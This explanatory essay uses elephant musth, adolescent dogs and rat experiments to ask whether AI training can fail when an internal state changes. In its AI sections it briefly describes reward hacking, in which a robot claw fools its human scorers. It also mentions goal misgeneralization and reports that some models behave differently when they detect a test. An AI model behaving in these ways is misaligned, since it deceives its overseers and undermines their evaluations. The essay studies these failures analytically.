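# Trained Behavior That Fails When an Internal State Changes: Musth, Rut and AI Alignment

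## What does it mean for training to fail when an internal state changes?

Musth is a condition that adult bull elephants enter, usually about once a year, for weeks or months. Testosterone rises steeply, glands at the temples leak a dark fluid, and many bulls become aggressive and stop obeying their handlers. Afterwards they generally settle down again. The pattern interests people worried about artificial intelligence (AI) because it suggests that a creature can be well trained, stay well trained, and still become dangerous because of a change inside it.

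Keil's *Musth as a biosocial event* follows one such bull, Babul, through a musth of two to three months in Assam, in northeast India. Babul lived at a forest camp with three other elephants and a group of mahouts, the men who handle and ride them. Before musth he was good-tempered and a little aloof, and he worked with his two regular mahouts and occasionally with a senior mahout named Bharat. During musth, both regular mahouts went home for a day and left Bharat in charge. Babul no longer took Bharat's instructions, and Bharat could not guide him safely at close quarters, so he drove the bull to water from a distance with a slingshot. The two regular mahouts worked with Babul throughout musth with only minor outward changes. The camp's ordinary routines returned when musth subsided.

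### Drives, drive states and trained behavior

On the usual account, the strength of Babul's drives changed. A drive is a motivation, such as hunger, sex or aggression, that pushes an animal toward certain actions. *General Principles of Motivation*, a chapter in a Macmillan psychology textbook, defines it as an internal condition that orients an individual toward one category of goals and that can rise and then fall again. A drive state is the strength of an animal's drives at a given time, which depends partly on hormones and bodily needs. Psychologists often use the two terms for the same thing, but the distinction helps with Babul. A bull can mate and fight outside musth too, so the drives themselves were there all year.

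Psychologists can't observe a drive directly, so they infer it when an animal works harder for a goal, or puts up with more discomfort to reach it, at some times than at others in the same surroundings. This inference can be circular, as when we say a bull attacks because he is aggressive and know he is aggressive because he attacks. Musth mostly avoids this problem because hormones provide separate evidence. Brown, Corea and colleagues (2022), in *Guidelines on management and care of captive Elephant bulls in Musth*, written for the Asian elephant group of the International Union for Conservation of Nature, put testosterone and related hormones at 10 to 20 times their baseline level in full musth. Anyone who claims that an AI system has something like a drive state needs the same kind of evidence, some sign of the state other than the bad behavior it is supposed to explain.

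Hunger is the more familiar drive, but it is a slightly misleading guide to musth. Hunger helps keep the body's chemistry within limits, and eating ends it. Sex serves reproduction and corrects no shortage in the body, so a keeper has no equivalent of a meal to settle a bull in musth before the day's work. The two drives do affect the mind in a similar way. As a drive strengthens, according to Bhatia and Loewenstein in *Drive States*, attention narrows to whatever would satisfy it and other things lose value. They cite an experiment in which male undergraduates answered questions in a normal state and while sexually aroused, and were more impatient about money as well as sex when aroused. If something similar happens in a bull, then a mahout's rewards and threats matter less to him during musth than they did a month earlier, even though he knows the commands as well as ever. Keil's mahouts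 explained it differently, saying that a bull in that condition no longer understands or recognizes them.

Trained behavior is what an animal does because people taught it. Crawley, Lahdenperä and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating changes within the handling system of the largest semi-captive population*, describe how mahouts train timber elephants in Myanmar. Calves stay with their mothers until the age of four or five, with little human contact. Mahouts then tame them over about a month, restraining each calf in a cradle while they rub it and sing to it, until it is used to people and accepts a rider. People have never domesticated elephants through selective breeding, so mahouts have to tame each new calf.

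Elephants trained this way usually learn to obey particular people. Handlers told Crawley and colleagues that 44% of their elephants obeyed only their own mahout, 35% also obeyed some others, and 21% obeyed everyone. In the behavioral tests of *Influence of handler relationships and experience on health parameters*, older elephants completed the task for their own mahouts more than 99% of the time. Babul's refusal to obey Bharat was therefore less unusual than it would have been in an elephant that obeyed everyone.

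A state-dependent breakdown is the failure of trained behavior when an internal state changes, although the training itself has not been reversed. This excludes an animal that has forgotten its commands, learned a new habit in their place, or never learned them properly. The practical sign is that the old behavior returns without retraining, as Babul's did. In a much smaller laboratory example, *Mechanisms Underlying the Risk to Develop Drug Addiction* reports that fruit flies that have learned to link a cue with sugar act on that memory only when hungry.

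Not every attack by a trained elephant fits the definition. Elephants outside musth also injure and kill people, and WellBeing International's *The Asian Elephant* (2023) cautions that no single cause explains those cases. The boundaries of musth are also unclear. Brown and colleagues warn that many killings by captive bulls happen within two weeks after the signs of musth disappear, while testosterone is still falling.

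### What a language model keeps and what it computes afresh

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to each word or part of a word that could come next. It writes by picking one according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models.

The model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. Its weights are the numbers that training sets and that normally stay fixed in use. The context is all the text the model has when it produces its next output, including the operator's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user has supplied. The activations are the temporary values the network computes while it processes the context. Each layer combines the previous layer's activations with its own weights, and the last layer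 yields the probabilities. A new conversation brings a new context and therefore new activations, but the weights stay the same. Some products save notes from one conversation for the next, but the model receives them as part of its context.

A comparison of two rough formulas shows where the trouble starts. An animal's behavior depends on at least three things:

behavior = g(learning, drive state, situation)

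In a state-dependent breakdown the drive state changes while the learning and the situation stay put. For a language model in use, the corresponding line has only two terms:

probabilities of the next piece of text = f(weights, context)

The activations add nothing further, because the weights and the context together determine them. The same model given the same context twice will compute the same probabilities both times, apart from small numerical differences, and only the random pick will differ. Babul met the same man on the same hillside and behaved differently because something in Babul's body had changed in between. A model has no body that could change in this way, so anything like a drive state would have to come in through the context.

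Language models are trained in two broad stages. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's weights so that it gets better at predicting an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant with a set character. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns to simulate many different characters during pretraining, and that post-training elicits and refines one of them, called the Assistant. Anthropic, which published the work, is confident that this is an important part of how current assistants behave, but less sure that it is the whole explanation. It leaves open whether post-training also gives a model goals beyond producing plausible text. Some post-training targets character directly, and this is the closest equivalent in a language model to Babul's taming. The RLHF Book's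 *An Introduction to Character Training* (2026) describes methods for training traits, values and manner into the weights, so that the same character underlies every conversation.

Much of post-training uses reward, a number that scores what the model did. The training procedure changes the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Often the scores come from a second model that has learned to predict which outputs people prefer. Reward differs from the food a mahout gives an elephant because it acts by changing the weights during training, and a model in ordinary use normally receives none.

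A reward can also fail to match what the trainer wanted. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a simulated robot claw that was supposed to learn from human feedback to grab a ball. The system instead learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping to the people scoring it. Getting the reward without doing the intended task is called reward hacking. It can be a failure of the training itself, without any change of state, so it falls outside the definition of a state-dependent breakdown even when the result looks just as bad.

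Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets in use. Ngo and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that training ends before use begins, so whatever the system does in a new situation follows from how training left it. They use the term goal misgeneralization for one bad outcome, in which a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its trainers did not intend. Even a small shift can matter. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for an international expert assessment, some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behavior to match. This looks a little like an animal that behaves for one person and not for another. But here the situation changed, and it remains to be shown whether anything inside the model changed that deserves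 to be called a state.

### Three questions about the comparison

Asking whether musth is a good model for AI failure means asking three things at once, and the answers need not agree:

- Does an AI system have an internal state that can change as a drive does?
- Do its failures follow such changes?
- Do those failures run the same course as musth, and do the same remedies work?

The formulas above don't settle whether there is such a state. They rule out a change while the context stays the same, but something in the context could still bring on a pattern of activations that acts like a hormone. A rise in testosterone alters what a bull will do in many different situations, and it lasts. A pattern of activations would be a serious candidate if it persisted through a long conversation and pushed many unrelated decisions in the same direction, but not if it only represented the sentence the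 model is reading.

Even a system with such states might fail for other reasons, just as elephants outside musth sometimes kill. To connect a failure to a state, one would want the failure to appear and disappear with the state. It would be stronger evidence if an experimenter set the state directly and the failure followed. Babul's case doesn't meet this standard by itself. Keil observed one bull and reports no hormone measurements. On the day Bharat lost control, the two men Babul knew best were also away, so their absence may have mattered as well as the musth. Linking the loss of control to musth therefore requires the wider evidence on elephants. Similarly, a single striking chatbot transcript isn't enough to link a failure to an internal state.

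The question about course and remedies matters most to whoever manages the system. Glaeser, Edwards and colleagues (2022), in *Characterization of Longitudinal Testosterone, Cortisol, and Musth in Male Asian Elephants*, followed four bulls at the Oregon Zoo for 9 to 22 years, and all of them had regular annual musth. Brown and colleagues accordingly advise keepers to record each episode, use the records to predict the next, and move bulls known to be dangerous away from people at the earliest signs. This advice depends on musth recurring, showing early signs and ending. If a particular wording in the context triggers an AI failure, the failure has no season, so a log of past dates would be useless for predicting it, though a log of past wordings might help.

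### Three claims that people run together

People sometimes draw one lesson from the elephant's story, roughly that you can train a powerful animal but never really tame it. That lesson combines at least three claims, and each can be true without the others.

One possible meaning is that training did not remove the drive. This is clearly true of elephants. Taming gets a calf used to people and to a rider, but it does not act on the hormones that will rise years later. WellBeing International doubts that even selective breeding could eliminate musth by itself. A remaining drive makes a breakdown possible, but does not establish when or whether one will happen. The AI version would be that post-training leaves in place much of what pretraining put there. This is compatible with the account that Marks and colleagues give, in which post-training brings out one character among many. But being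 able to simulate a character is a weaker condition than having a motivation that is already acting on an animal, so the AI version needs a further argument to connect the two.

The claim that a drive returns on a schedule is separate from the claim that it survives training. Fear is also a drive that training does not remove, but Bhatia and Loewenstein point out that perceived threats in the surroundings trigger it, so it follows no schedule. Musth itself is only roughly periodic. Some bulls enter it more than once a year and others unpredictably, rich food makes it more likely, and an older, dominant bull nearby can suppress it in a younger one. Accepting that AI training leaves something unwanted behind does not yet give us a reason to expect it to return at regular intervals.

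The last claim is that the animal is dangerous because it is stronger than its keeper. In 2017, a bull named Ekasit was in musth in Chiang Mai, Thailand, with a mahout on his back, when he turned, seized his owner with his trunk and crushed him to death (Somvichian-Clausen, 2017). Musth may explain why he attacked, but the man died because of Ekasit's size, which was the same all year. A rabbit whose mood changed as drastically would be a nuisance rather than a threat to its keeper's life.

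The remedies can be separated in the same way. Drugs that lower testosterone act on the drive, though Brown and colleagues warn that they don't guarantee that a bull will be calm or safe to work with. Records of past episodes address the schedule. Keepers at the Oregon Zoo never share a space with the bulls, which protects them from the animals' strength whatever state the animals are in. The worry that an AI system might become more capable than the people overseeing it likewise doesn't depend on the system having anything like musth. A model that misbehaves in certain contexts can do far less damage if it can only write in a chat window than if it can run commands on other people's computers.

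## How much of an animal's training is lost in musth, rut and puberty?

In the few cases that anyone has described closely, a bull elephant in musth loses some trained behavior and keeps some, depending on how far musth has advanced and who is giving the command. Saying that his training "fails" can therefore mislead, because it suggests that he stops obeying everyone, in everything, until musth has passed. Adolescent dogs are a useful comparison, as are male deer in rut, though the evidence on deer is much thinner.

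### How a musth runs

Musth builds up, peaks and fades. Glaeser and colleagues compared years of blood samples from four zoo bulls with the keepers' daily notes and found that behavior generally changed first. The two standard physical signs, fluid from the temples and a steady dribble of urine, appeared as testosterone began to rise or within a few weeks. They counted a bull as in musth when his testosterone stayed above 10 nanograms per milliliter for more than four weeks and he showed outward signs.

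| Bull | Age during the study | Median testosterone between musths (ng/ml) | Median testosterone in musth (ng/ml) | Usual season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male 1 | about 34–43 | 1.98 | 82.10 | late winter to midsummer |
| Male 2 | 32–54 | 2.89 | 38.47 | late winter to midsummer |
| Male 3 | about 34–44 | 0.51 | 17.23 | late summer to winter |
| Male 4 | 12–32 | 0.69 | 36.72 | midsummer to late fall |

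Each bull's typical level rose at least thirteenfold, and Male 4's rose more than fiftyfold. But no single level marks the start of musth. On average, Male 3 entered and left it at about 18 ng/ml and Male 1 at about 72. In some years Male 1 had two shorter spells instead of one long one. In the 1990s the two oldest bulls sometimes went straight back into musth, and the keepers blamed the sudden return to full rations. They began increasing the food slowly, and by 2001 these relapses were rare.

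The length of musth varied widely in a larger sample. For *Hormonal variation and temporal dynamics of musth in Asian elephants*, LaDue, Hunt and colleagues (2023) collected dung about weekly from 26 bulls at ten American facilities for roughly 14 months, and confirmed 32 musths in 17 of them. The average musth lasted 92 days, the shortest 22 and the longest 210, so Babul's two to three months were ordinary. The other nine bulls had no confirmed musth, although several were in their prime.

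Cooperation also declines gradually. The Oregon keepers scored behavior from 0 to 4. A bull at 1 was somewhat "spacey" or uncooperative, and a bull at 2 was reluctant to move and occasionally banged on doors. Only a bull at 4 was very aggressive and refused to move. A bull can therefore be slow and irritable for much of his musth and still do what the keepers ask.

### Is testosterone the whole cause?

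Researchers partly use testosterone to decide when a bull is in musth, so a high level during musth is partly true by definition. Cases where the hormone rises without the outward signs are more informative. LaDue and colleagues found 19 periods, in 11 bulls, when testosterone-type hormones rose without any fluid from the temples or dribbling of urine. These periods lasted 31 days on average, and their peaks were about an eighth as high as in musth. Perhaps the hormones must rise further or for longer before the signs appear, or perhaps something else must also change. The lower peaks are only weak evidence for the first explanation, because LaDue and colleagues had already excluded some candidate musths for peaking too low.

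Cortisol, which the adrenal glands release in response to stress and physical demand, also rises during musth. In the Oregon bulls it averaged 26.5 ng/ml between musths and 35.7 during them, an increase of about a third, while average testosterone rose tenfold. Glaeser and colleagues suggest that musth may simply be physically demanding, since bulls eat less and lose weight. It is less clear whether musth is stressful in itself.

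Ghosal, Ganswindt and colleagues (2013), in *Endocrine Correlates of Musth in Free-Ranging Asian Elephants*, collected dung from 60 wild bulls in Kaziranga National Park, Assam, 27 of them in musth. The musth bulls had clearly higher levels of testosterone-type hormones than the others, but their stress hormone levels did not differ significantly. Ghosal and colleagues therefore blame captivity for the stress that other researchers had found in captive Asian bulls. A bull in musth would normally roam widely in search of females, and a captive one fights the chains that stop him. If this is right, part of the loss of training that seems to be caused by musth is a reaction to being tied up.

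The wild result doesn't establish this, though. Ghosal and colleagues sampled most of the bulls only once, and they measured hormones in dung, whereas most studies of captive Asian bulls had used blood. The use of dung alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because dung from the American zoo bulls did show a rise in stress hormones during musth. But that rise was only about 14%, and single samples from wild bulls could easily have missed a change that small.

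A bull's age, body condition and company also affect musth. LaDue, Vandercone and colleagues (2022), in *Social Behavior and Group Formation in Male Asian Elephants*, saw musth in zoo bulls as young as 11, but only in bulls over 20 in a national park in Sri Lanka. Older males may partly explain the difference. Keerthipriya and Vidya (2019), in *A Comparison of the Occurrence of Musth in the Kabini Elephant Population*, describe older musth bulls harassing younger ones until they leave the group or stop showing signs of musth.

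In the American zoos, bulls who spent more time near other males had lower levels of testosterone-type hormones overall but longer musths. Fatter bulls had shorter musths. These are associations among a few dozen animals whose keepers decided what they ate and which elephants they met, so they don't show what would happen if a keeper changed one of these conditions for a particular bull. They do make it unlikely that two equally well-trained bulls will be equally hard to handle in musth.

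### Babul and his two mahouts

Keil had known Babul for some months when the musth began. He returned to the camp after two weeks away and stepped back about five meters as the bull walked down the path. Bharat told him to go at least twice as far. Even then, Babul stopped and turned toward him with his ears spread. Oupe, one of the two regular mahouts, walked beside the bull, tapping his hind leg with a sharpened bamboo stick and repeating the command for "forward", and Babul kept going down the path with him.

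The mahouts called an elephant in musth *gorom*, or hot, when he was agitated and touchy, and *pagol*, or mad, when he was so hot that he no longer responded to commands. Babul moved between the two over the following weeks. The mahouts expected him to attack strangers, so they warned the villagers to stay away. They kept the camp's other bull in a different part of the forest all day. The older female avoided Babul on her own, while a younger female sought him out. One night he pulled down the tree he was chained to, and the mahouts found him wandering in the forest the next day.

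One evening Keil remarked on how little seemed to have changed between Babul and his two regular mahouts, Oupe and Bhupen. Oupe then brought out the clothes he kept for working with Babul. He wore the same shirt, sweater, trousers and woolen hat every day of the musth and never washed them. While wearing them he kept away from the other elephants, and if he shared a cigarette with the other mahouts, he washed his hands and forearms in the stream before going back. The mahouts believe that smell is an elephant's main sense, and Oupe wanted to smell only of himself and Babul. Keil describes only Oupe taking these precautions, so Bhupen may have managed without them.

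About four weeks into the musth, two young wild males attacked Babul at night and one of them gored him. He was still in musth, but he stayed placid while his mahouts treated the wounds. Any elephant would find it hard to let people handle an injury, so this is striking evidence that he was still tame toward these men. But the injury had also weakened him, and a weakened bull may be easier to handle whatever his hormone levels.

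Even Bharat, who had to keep his distance and use a slingshot, kept some control over Babul. After Babul had drunk, Bharat managed to tether him in the forest for the rest of the day.

The loss was partial and depended on the person. In the same musth, Babul walked on command beside Oupe, went where Bharat wanted only under threat, and was ready to attack people he didn't know. We can't tell from this case which difference between the men mattered. Unlike Oupe and Bhupen, Bharat didn't work with Babul every day, and he also carried the smell of other elephants. Sending Bharat out in Oupe's clothes would have tested the smell explanation, but it could have put him in danger.

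The regular mahouts also had something to gain from seeming irreplaceable, because they had a grievance with the camp's owner at the time. Keil thinks their day away strengthened their bargaining position. This doesn't make Bharat's difficulties less real, but it is a reason not to treat them as neutral evidence of the two men's special bond with Babul.

The records from Oregon fit the same partial pattern. Elephants there learn to give blood from an ear or a leg without sedation, and staff took samples weekly. Glaeser and colleagues had 1,099 cortisol samples from Male 2 covering about 22 years, or roughly 50 a year. He could hardly have supplied that many if he had refused through every musth, so a trained routine can survive musth. The keepers worked from the other side of a barrier, however, so the records don't show that a person could safely have stood beside him. If he refused in some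 weeks, those weeks would also just have no sample.

Near the end of his life, Male 2 had to take tuberculosis drugs by mouth, but he usually lost his appetite during musth. Staff adjusted his feeding so that he went into only a mild musth, and he kept cooperating with the treatment. The keepers preserved the trained behavior by weakening the musth, whereas Oupe had worked on the relationship.

### Adolescent dogs

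Puberty in dogs is milder than musth, but researchers have directly measured obedience during it. Asher, England and colleagues (2020), in *Teenage dogs?*, studied candidate guide dogs in the United Kingdom. Each dog lived with a volunteer carer from two or three months old until about a year old.

In the main test, the carer and a stranger each told the dog to sit, a command it already knew well. The same two people tested the dog at 5 months old, before adolescence, and again at 8 months, during adolescence. The sample was 93 Labrador retrievers, golden retrievers and crosses of the two. Of these, 82 took the test at 5 months, 80 at 8 months and 69 at both ages.

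The odds that a dog would keep ignoring its carer's command to sit were 2.14 times as high at 8 months as at 5 months. The odds are the chance of ignoring the command divided by the chance of obeying it. For example, if 20% of dogs had ignored the carer at 5 months, about 35% would have done so at 8 months. With a stranger, the odds of ignoring the command fell to 0.40 times their 5-month value, so the dogs had become better at sitting for someone they hardly knew.

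These results are statistically weaker than the published confidence intervals suggest. For the carer, the paper gives a 95% interval of 1.46 to 3.11, well above 1, the value for no change. That interval is inconsistent with the reported p-value of 0.044, which is only just below the usual cutoff of 0.05. The printed interval appears to cover one standard error on each side instead of the usual two. Recalculated from the p-value, it runs from roughly 1.02 to 4.5. The result for the stranger has the same problem. The sit test alone would therefore be weak support for a teenage phase.

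A second, larger dataset makes the phase more convincing. Carers of 285 dogs answered five questions about trainability when the dogs were 5, 8 and 12 months old. One question was whether the dog refused commands it had already shown it had learned, which is very close to the definition of a state-dependent breakdown. The carers' scores fell at 8 months, but by 12 months they were higher than at 5 months. Training supervisors, who knew the dogs less well than the carers they lived with, scored the same dogs and reported an improvement at 8 months.

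This is the opposite of what happened with the elephant Babul, who defied an occasional handler but kept working with the men he knew best. So trained behavior doesn't always survive longest with the most familiar person. Asher and colleagues think the dogs' behavior resembles conflict between human teenagers and their parents. At 8 months, dogs that were more distressed when separated from their carers were also less obedient to them, but there was no such link at 5 or 12 months. The researchers argue that general hormonal and brain changes can't be the whole explanation, since these would affect obedience to everybody.

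It is less certain that hormones caused the dip. Asher and colleagues recorded the start of puberty in a separate group of 70 females, but for the obedience results they inferred it from the dogs' ages. The recovery also doesn't prove that the old behavior came back without retraining, as it would in a state-dependent breakdown, because the dogs were in a training program throughout and some of the improvement by 12 months may be new learning. Puberty also happens only once and leaves a dog with a reorganized adult brain, whereas Babul could expect another musth the following year.

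Owners of pet dogs in the United Kingdom and Ireland describe a similar phase. Kinsman, Casey and colleagues (2025), in *Owner-Perceived Undesirable Behaviours in Young Dogs and Changes with Age*, asked owners about problem behavior when their dogs were 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18 months old. Owners reported trouble with recall (getting the dog to come when called) significantly less often at 6 and 18 months than at 9, 12 and 15 months. Jumping up at people didn't change significantly with age. The phase seems to have lasted longer than in the future guide dogs, but owners' reports are a less precise measure than a sit test, and many owners may not report a problem until it has lasted a while. At every age, more than half the owners reported no problem behavior.

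### Rut and the loss of fear

Rut is the nearest equivalent of musth in deer and other hoofed animals. Glaeser and colleagues describe it as similarly hard on the male's body, with stress hormones that rise along with mating, aggression and contests over rank. Stags of one species in one place come into rut in the same season, but the four Oregon bulls had no shared musth season.

Hormones alone don't explain the danger of a hand-reared stag. A wild stag in rut has just as much testosterone, but fear normally keeps him away from people. On this view, tameness is part of the danger, because a stag that people have bottle-fed since birth may have lost that fear and may come to treat his keeper as a rival.

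The elephant evidence only partly fits this. A farmer near Babul's camp told Keil that he had never seen a wild musth elephant behave as dangerously as working ones do. He assumed that the mahouts brought on the madness themselves, with food or a spell, to get out of work. Ghosal and colleagues also note that wild Asian bulls in musth don't necessarily show open aggression. They attribute the difference to restraint, but exposure could also produce it, since people have to handle working bulls every day and don't have to handle wild ones.

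Babul's behavior is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the fear explanation, because the people he tolerated best, Oupe and Bhupen, were presumably the ones he feared least. Familiarity may make an attack less likely on any given day but also put the keeper within reach on many more days. The Thai bull Ekasit killed his own owner, so familiarity does not always prevent an attack.

Hand-rearing may plausibly make a stag more dangerous in rut, but the evidence from elephants can't settle this. Testing it would require following hand-reared and mother-reared stags in similar enclosures before, during and after the rut, and recording how close each animal came to people and whether it attacked. Even a record of one hand-reared stag, as detailed as Babul's, would help.

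### Attacks outside musth, and what happens afterwards

The available counts don't show whether musth accounts for nearly all attacks on keepers, so they can't establish that trained elephants generally kill people because a change in internal state disrupts their training. Inter Press Service (2009) reported figures from a campaign group in Kerala, in southern India, that captive elephants killed 70 mahouts in the three years from January 2006, but the count doesn't separate bulls in musth from other elephants. The campaigner V. K. Venkitachalam blamed unskilled mahouts, overwork, starvation, stress and intoxicants, among other things, while an experienced elephant trainer said that unskilled keepers often miss the signs of musth. These explanations could apply to different deaths.

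Even the totals are disputed. In 2015, according to the Deccan Chronicle, a government minister in Kerala said captive elephants had killed three people, while Venkitachalam counted ten deaths from newspaper reports, five of them mahouts. Gore, Hutchins and Ray (2006), in *A review of injuries caused by elephants in captivity*, gathered records of zoo injuries from newspapers, zoo staff and the European Elephant Group, and warned that quality and detail varied by source. *Status of Mahouts and human-captive elephant conflict in three management systems* (2010) covers casualties among people who work with private, temple and forest-department elephants in Tamil Nadu, but the type of owner doesn't indicate whether a bull was in musth.

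A useful figure would also have to account for how long musth lasts. Suppose a bull spends 92 days a year in musth, about a quarter of the year, and half of all attacks happen then. His risk of attacking on any one day would be about three times higher in musth than outside it. Keepers usually handle bulls less during musth, so the difference in risk per hour of contact would be even larger. A keeper needs the daily risk to decide when to stay away, and the share of attacks outside musth to judge how much danger remains when it ends.

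The size of the loss could also be measured better. *Tusks, testosterone and personality in male Asian elephants* (Huguet, Seltmann and colleagues, 2025) used Myanmar mahouts' ratings of how often their bulls, when not in musth, showed each of 28 traits, including obedience and aggression. Repeating the questionnaire during musth would show which traits change and by how much, but only roughly, because mahouts rating the same bull agreed only weakly (0.19 on average, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

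How well a bull obeys commands after musth is harder to establish. Keil mentions no retraining when Babul's camp returned to its routines. Babul's injury did eventually lead to a lasting change in his rank relative to the other bull. But his case is a weak test of recovery, because two men kept giving him commands on most days of his musth. A bull whose keepers chain him apart for three months gets no practice. If he disobeyed afterwards, it would be hard to tell whether the musth, the lack of practice or the chaining was the cause.

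## How can a change of state undo training when nothing new is learned?

If a bull obeys again after musth without retraining, he must have kept what he learned, and something must have stopped him from acting on it. Experiments on rats and mice suggest three ways this could happen. The bull may be unable to recall his training in a new bodily state, he may have learned to restrain himself only in his usual state, or he may remember everything but want something else more. Instinctive drift is often discussed alongside these, but it takes weeks or months and probably depends on further learning.

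### Memories that depend on the body's state

An animal sometimes remembers best when its body is in the same state as when it learned. Psychologists call this state-dependent retrieval. Zarrindast and Khakpai (2020) review decades of experiments on it in *State-dependent memory and its modulation by different brain areas and neurotransmitters*. They describe a classic 1964 experiment by Donald Overton, in which animals learned a response under the sedative pentobarbital and later produced it only when they had the drug again.

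A drug can also stop an animal from forming memories or make it too drowsy to respond, so an experiment has to separate these effects from state dependence. Experimenters train some animals after an injection of the drug and others after saline, then test half of each group on the drug and half on saline. If the drug stopped animals from forming memories, those trained on it would do badly in both tests. If it made them too drowsy, every animal tested on it would do badly. If the behavior is state-dependent, animals should do well when the two injections match and badly when they differ.

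Results with sedatives of the Valium family are mixed. *Benzodiazepine-induced anterograde amnesia* describes several experiments that measure how long an animal hesitates before going back into a chamber where it had a bad experience. Animals given diazepam (Valium) 30 minutes before training and again 30 minutes before the test hesitated about as long as undrugged animals, as state dependence predicts. Mice given lorazepam before training went back in sooner than the others, whichever treatment they had before the test, so the drug seems to have weakened the memory itself. In that experiment, and in another with midazolam, animals trained undrugged still remembered the danger when tested on the drug. Their situation is the closest to that of a bull in musth, who learned his commands in an ordinary state and hears them in an altered one.

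*Post Traumatic Stress Disorder and Substance Use Disorder as Two Pathologies* reports that state dependence, when it appears, usually disrupts memory only moderately but can occasionally cause complete amnesia.

Researchers can also produce the effect by changing the brain directly. In *State-dependent memory retrieval*, Wang, Chen and colleagues trained mice to respond to one sound and hold back at another while activity in the mammillary bodies, two small structures at the base of the brain, was low. Later the mice tended to get the task right only when the researchers lowered that activity again. Scans suggested that this state prepared certain brain regions before the sound played, and silencing those regions at that moment kept the mice from retrieving the matching memory. In *State-Dependent Memory Mechanisms Insights from Neural Circuits and Clinical Implications*, Liu, Zhang and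 colleagues (2025) argue that bodily states also affect how the brain stores memories, partly by reorganizing its circuits. A state that lasts for months might therefore change how an animal stores memories, as well as whether it can retrieve them.

Keil's mahouts came close to this idea when they said that a bull in musth no longer understands or recognizes them. Elephants do learn their commands as calves, years before their first musth. But Babul walked on when Oupe said "forward" during the same musth in which he refused to obey Bharat. A bull who can't recall a command can't obey it for anyone, unless a man's familiar voice or smell helps him recall it. Similarly, the adolescent dogs got better at sitting for a stranger while they ignored their carers, so they had not forgotten what "sit" meant. Failed recall might play a part at the height of musth, when a bull responds to nobody, but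 it doesn't explain selective disobedience well.

### Restraint learned in only one state

Much of what a keeper wants from a bull is restraint, and the restraint an animal learns can depend on its internal state. Psychologists usually study learned restraint through extinction, in which they teach an animal to do something for a reward and then withhold the reward until the animal stops doing it. In *Hunger as a Context*, Schepers and Bouton (2017) tested whether rats would still hold back when their hunger changed.

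The rats first learned to press a lever for sucrose or sweet, fatty pellets while they were full. They trained in one 30-minute session a day for 12 days, according to Nutrition Insight's *Satiety can prompt a desire to eat more, researchers find*. For the next four days, the rats were hungry and pressing the lever earned them nothing. University of Vermont's *When Does Dieting Get Hard* reports that they had no food for 23 hours a day in this phase and soon stopped pressing. When Schepers and Bouton tested them again, the rats pressed far more often when full than when hungry.

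Hunger had become a signal that pressing the lever no longer produced food, much as a particular room might have. If hunger only strengthened the drive to eat, hungry rats should have pressed more. A bodily state can therefore affect behavior by marking a situation as well as by making an animal want something more.

*Hunger as a Context* does not establish why fullness made the rats press again. They were also full when they first learned to press, so fullness may have reminded them of the original lesson, or it may just have removed hunger as a signal to hold back. The distinction matters for musth because a young bull entering it for the first time isn't returning to an earlier state. Schepers and Bouton note that in research on other kinds of context, leaving the place where an animal learned to hold back can be enough to bring the behavior back.

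In *Contextual inference in learning and memory*, Heald, Lengyel and Wolpert distinguish proper learning, which creates or updates a memory, from apparent learning, which changes only how strongly an animal expresses memories it already has. On this view, an animal undergoing extinction stores a second memory alongside the first rather than simply erasing it, and acts on whichever fits the context it believes it is in. This would explain why an animal relearns an extinguished response faster than it first learned it, and why the response can return after a single reminder of the original outcome.

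Heald and colleagues also describe responses that return after extinction merely because time has passed. This complicates the study of musth, because a behavior that a mahout suppressed in January may reappear during musth in June even if the hormones had no effect on it.

This mechanism can explain a bull's aggression only if people taught him restraint mainly outside musth. That is plausible for his first musth, which comes years after taming. It is less plausible for an older bull whose mahouts keep working with him during musth, because he has practiced restraint in that state too. The mechanism also doesn't explain why he would want to attack. In extinction experiments, the experimenter first teaches the response, but nobody teaches a bull to challenge his rivals.

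### Wanting something that was repulsive two days earlier

An animal can also remember everything it learned and still act quite differently when it enters a state it has never been in before. Robinson and Berridge (2013) demonstrated this with 12 female rats and extremely salty water in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*.

When a metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, a pulse of salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, ran into the rat's mouth through an implanted tube. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, came before a pulse of sugar solution, and a third lever was followed by neither solution. The rats did not have to do anything to receive the solutions. After at least 50 pairings, they turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall when it appeared. They approached the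 sugar lever and nibbled it.

Robinson and Berridge then gave the rats two injections, a diuretic and a hormone, which together mimic the body's signals of severe salt shortage. The rats had never been short of salt before. The next day they saw the levers again, at first with no solution, so they could not discover that salt now tasted good. They approached, sniffed and gnawed the salt lever the first time it appeared. One rat went to the slot in the wall before the lever came out. Over the session the rats pressed the salt lever more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, while their behavior toward the other two levers hardly changed.

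The rats did not taste the salt again until after this test, when they responded to it mostly as they would to something pleasant. They also drank about 21 milliliters of a weaker salt solution, compared with about 3 normally.

Ordinary learning can't explain the rats' first approach, because strong salt had always been unpleasant for them. They must have remembered that the lever signaled saltiness, then judged saltiness anew by what their bodies needed. In a separate set of rats, the lever and the salt shortage together raised activity the most across several of the brain's reward regions. The shortage alone produced a smaller rise in fewer regions.

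Five days after the test, when the rats' salt levels had recovered, the lever had lost most of its attraction. Trained behavior also breaks down and recovers in musth, but the evidence for the rats' recovery is weaker than the evidence for the initial change. Robinson and Berridge describe the return to avoidance as partial. By then the rats had tasted the strong solution as pleasant, so new learning may have kept the lever mildly attractive.

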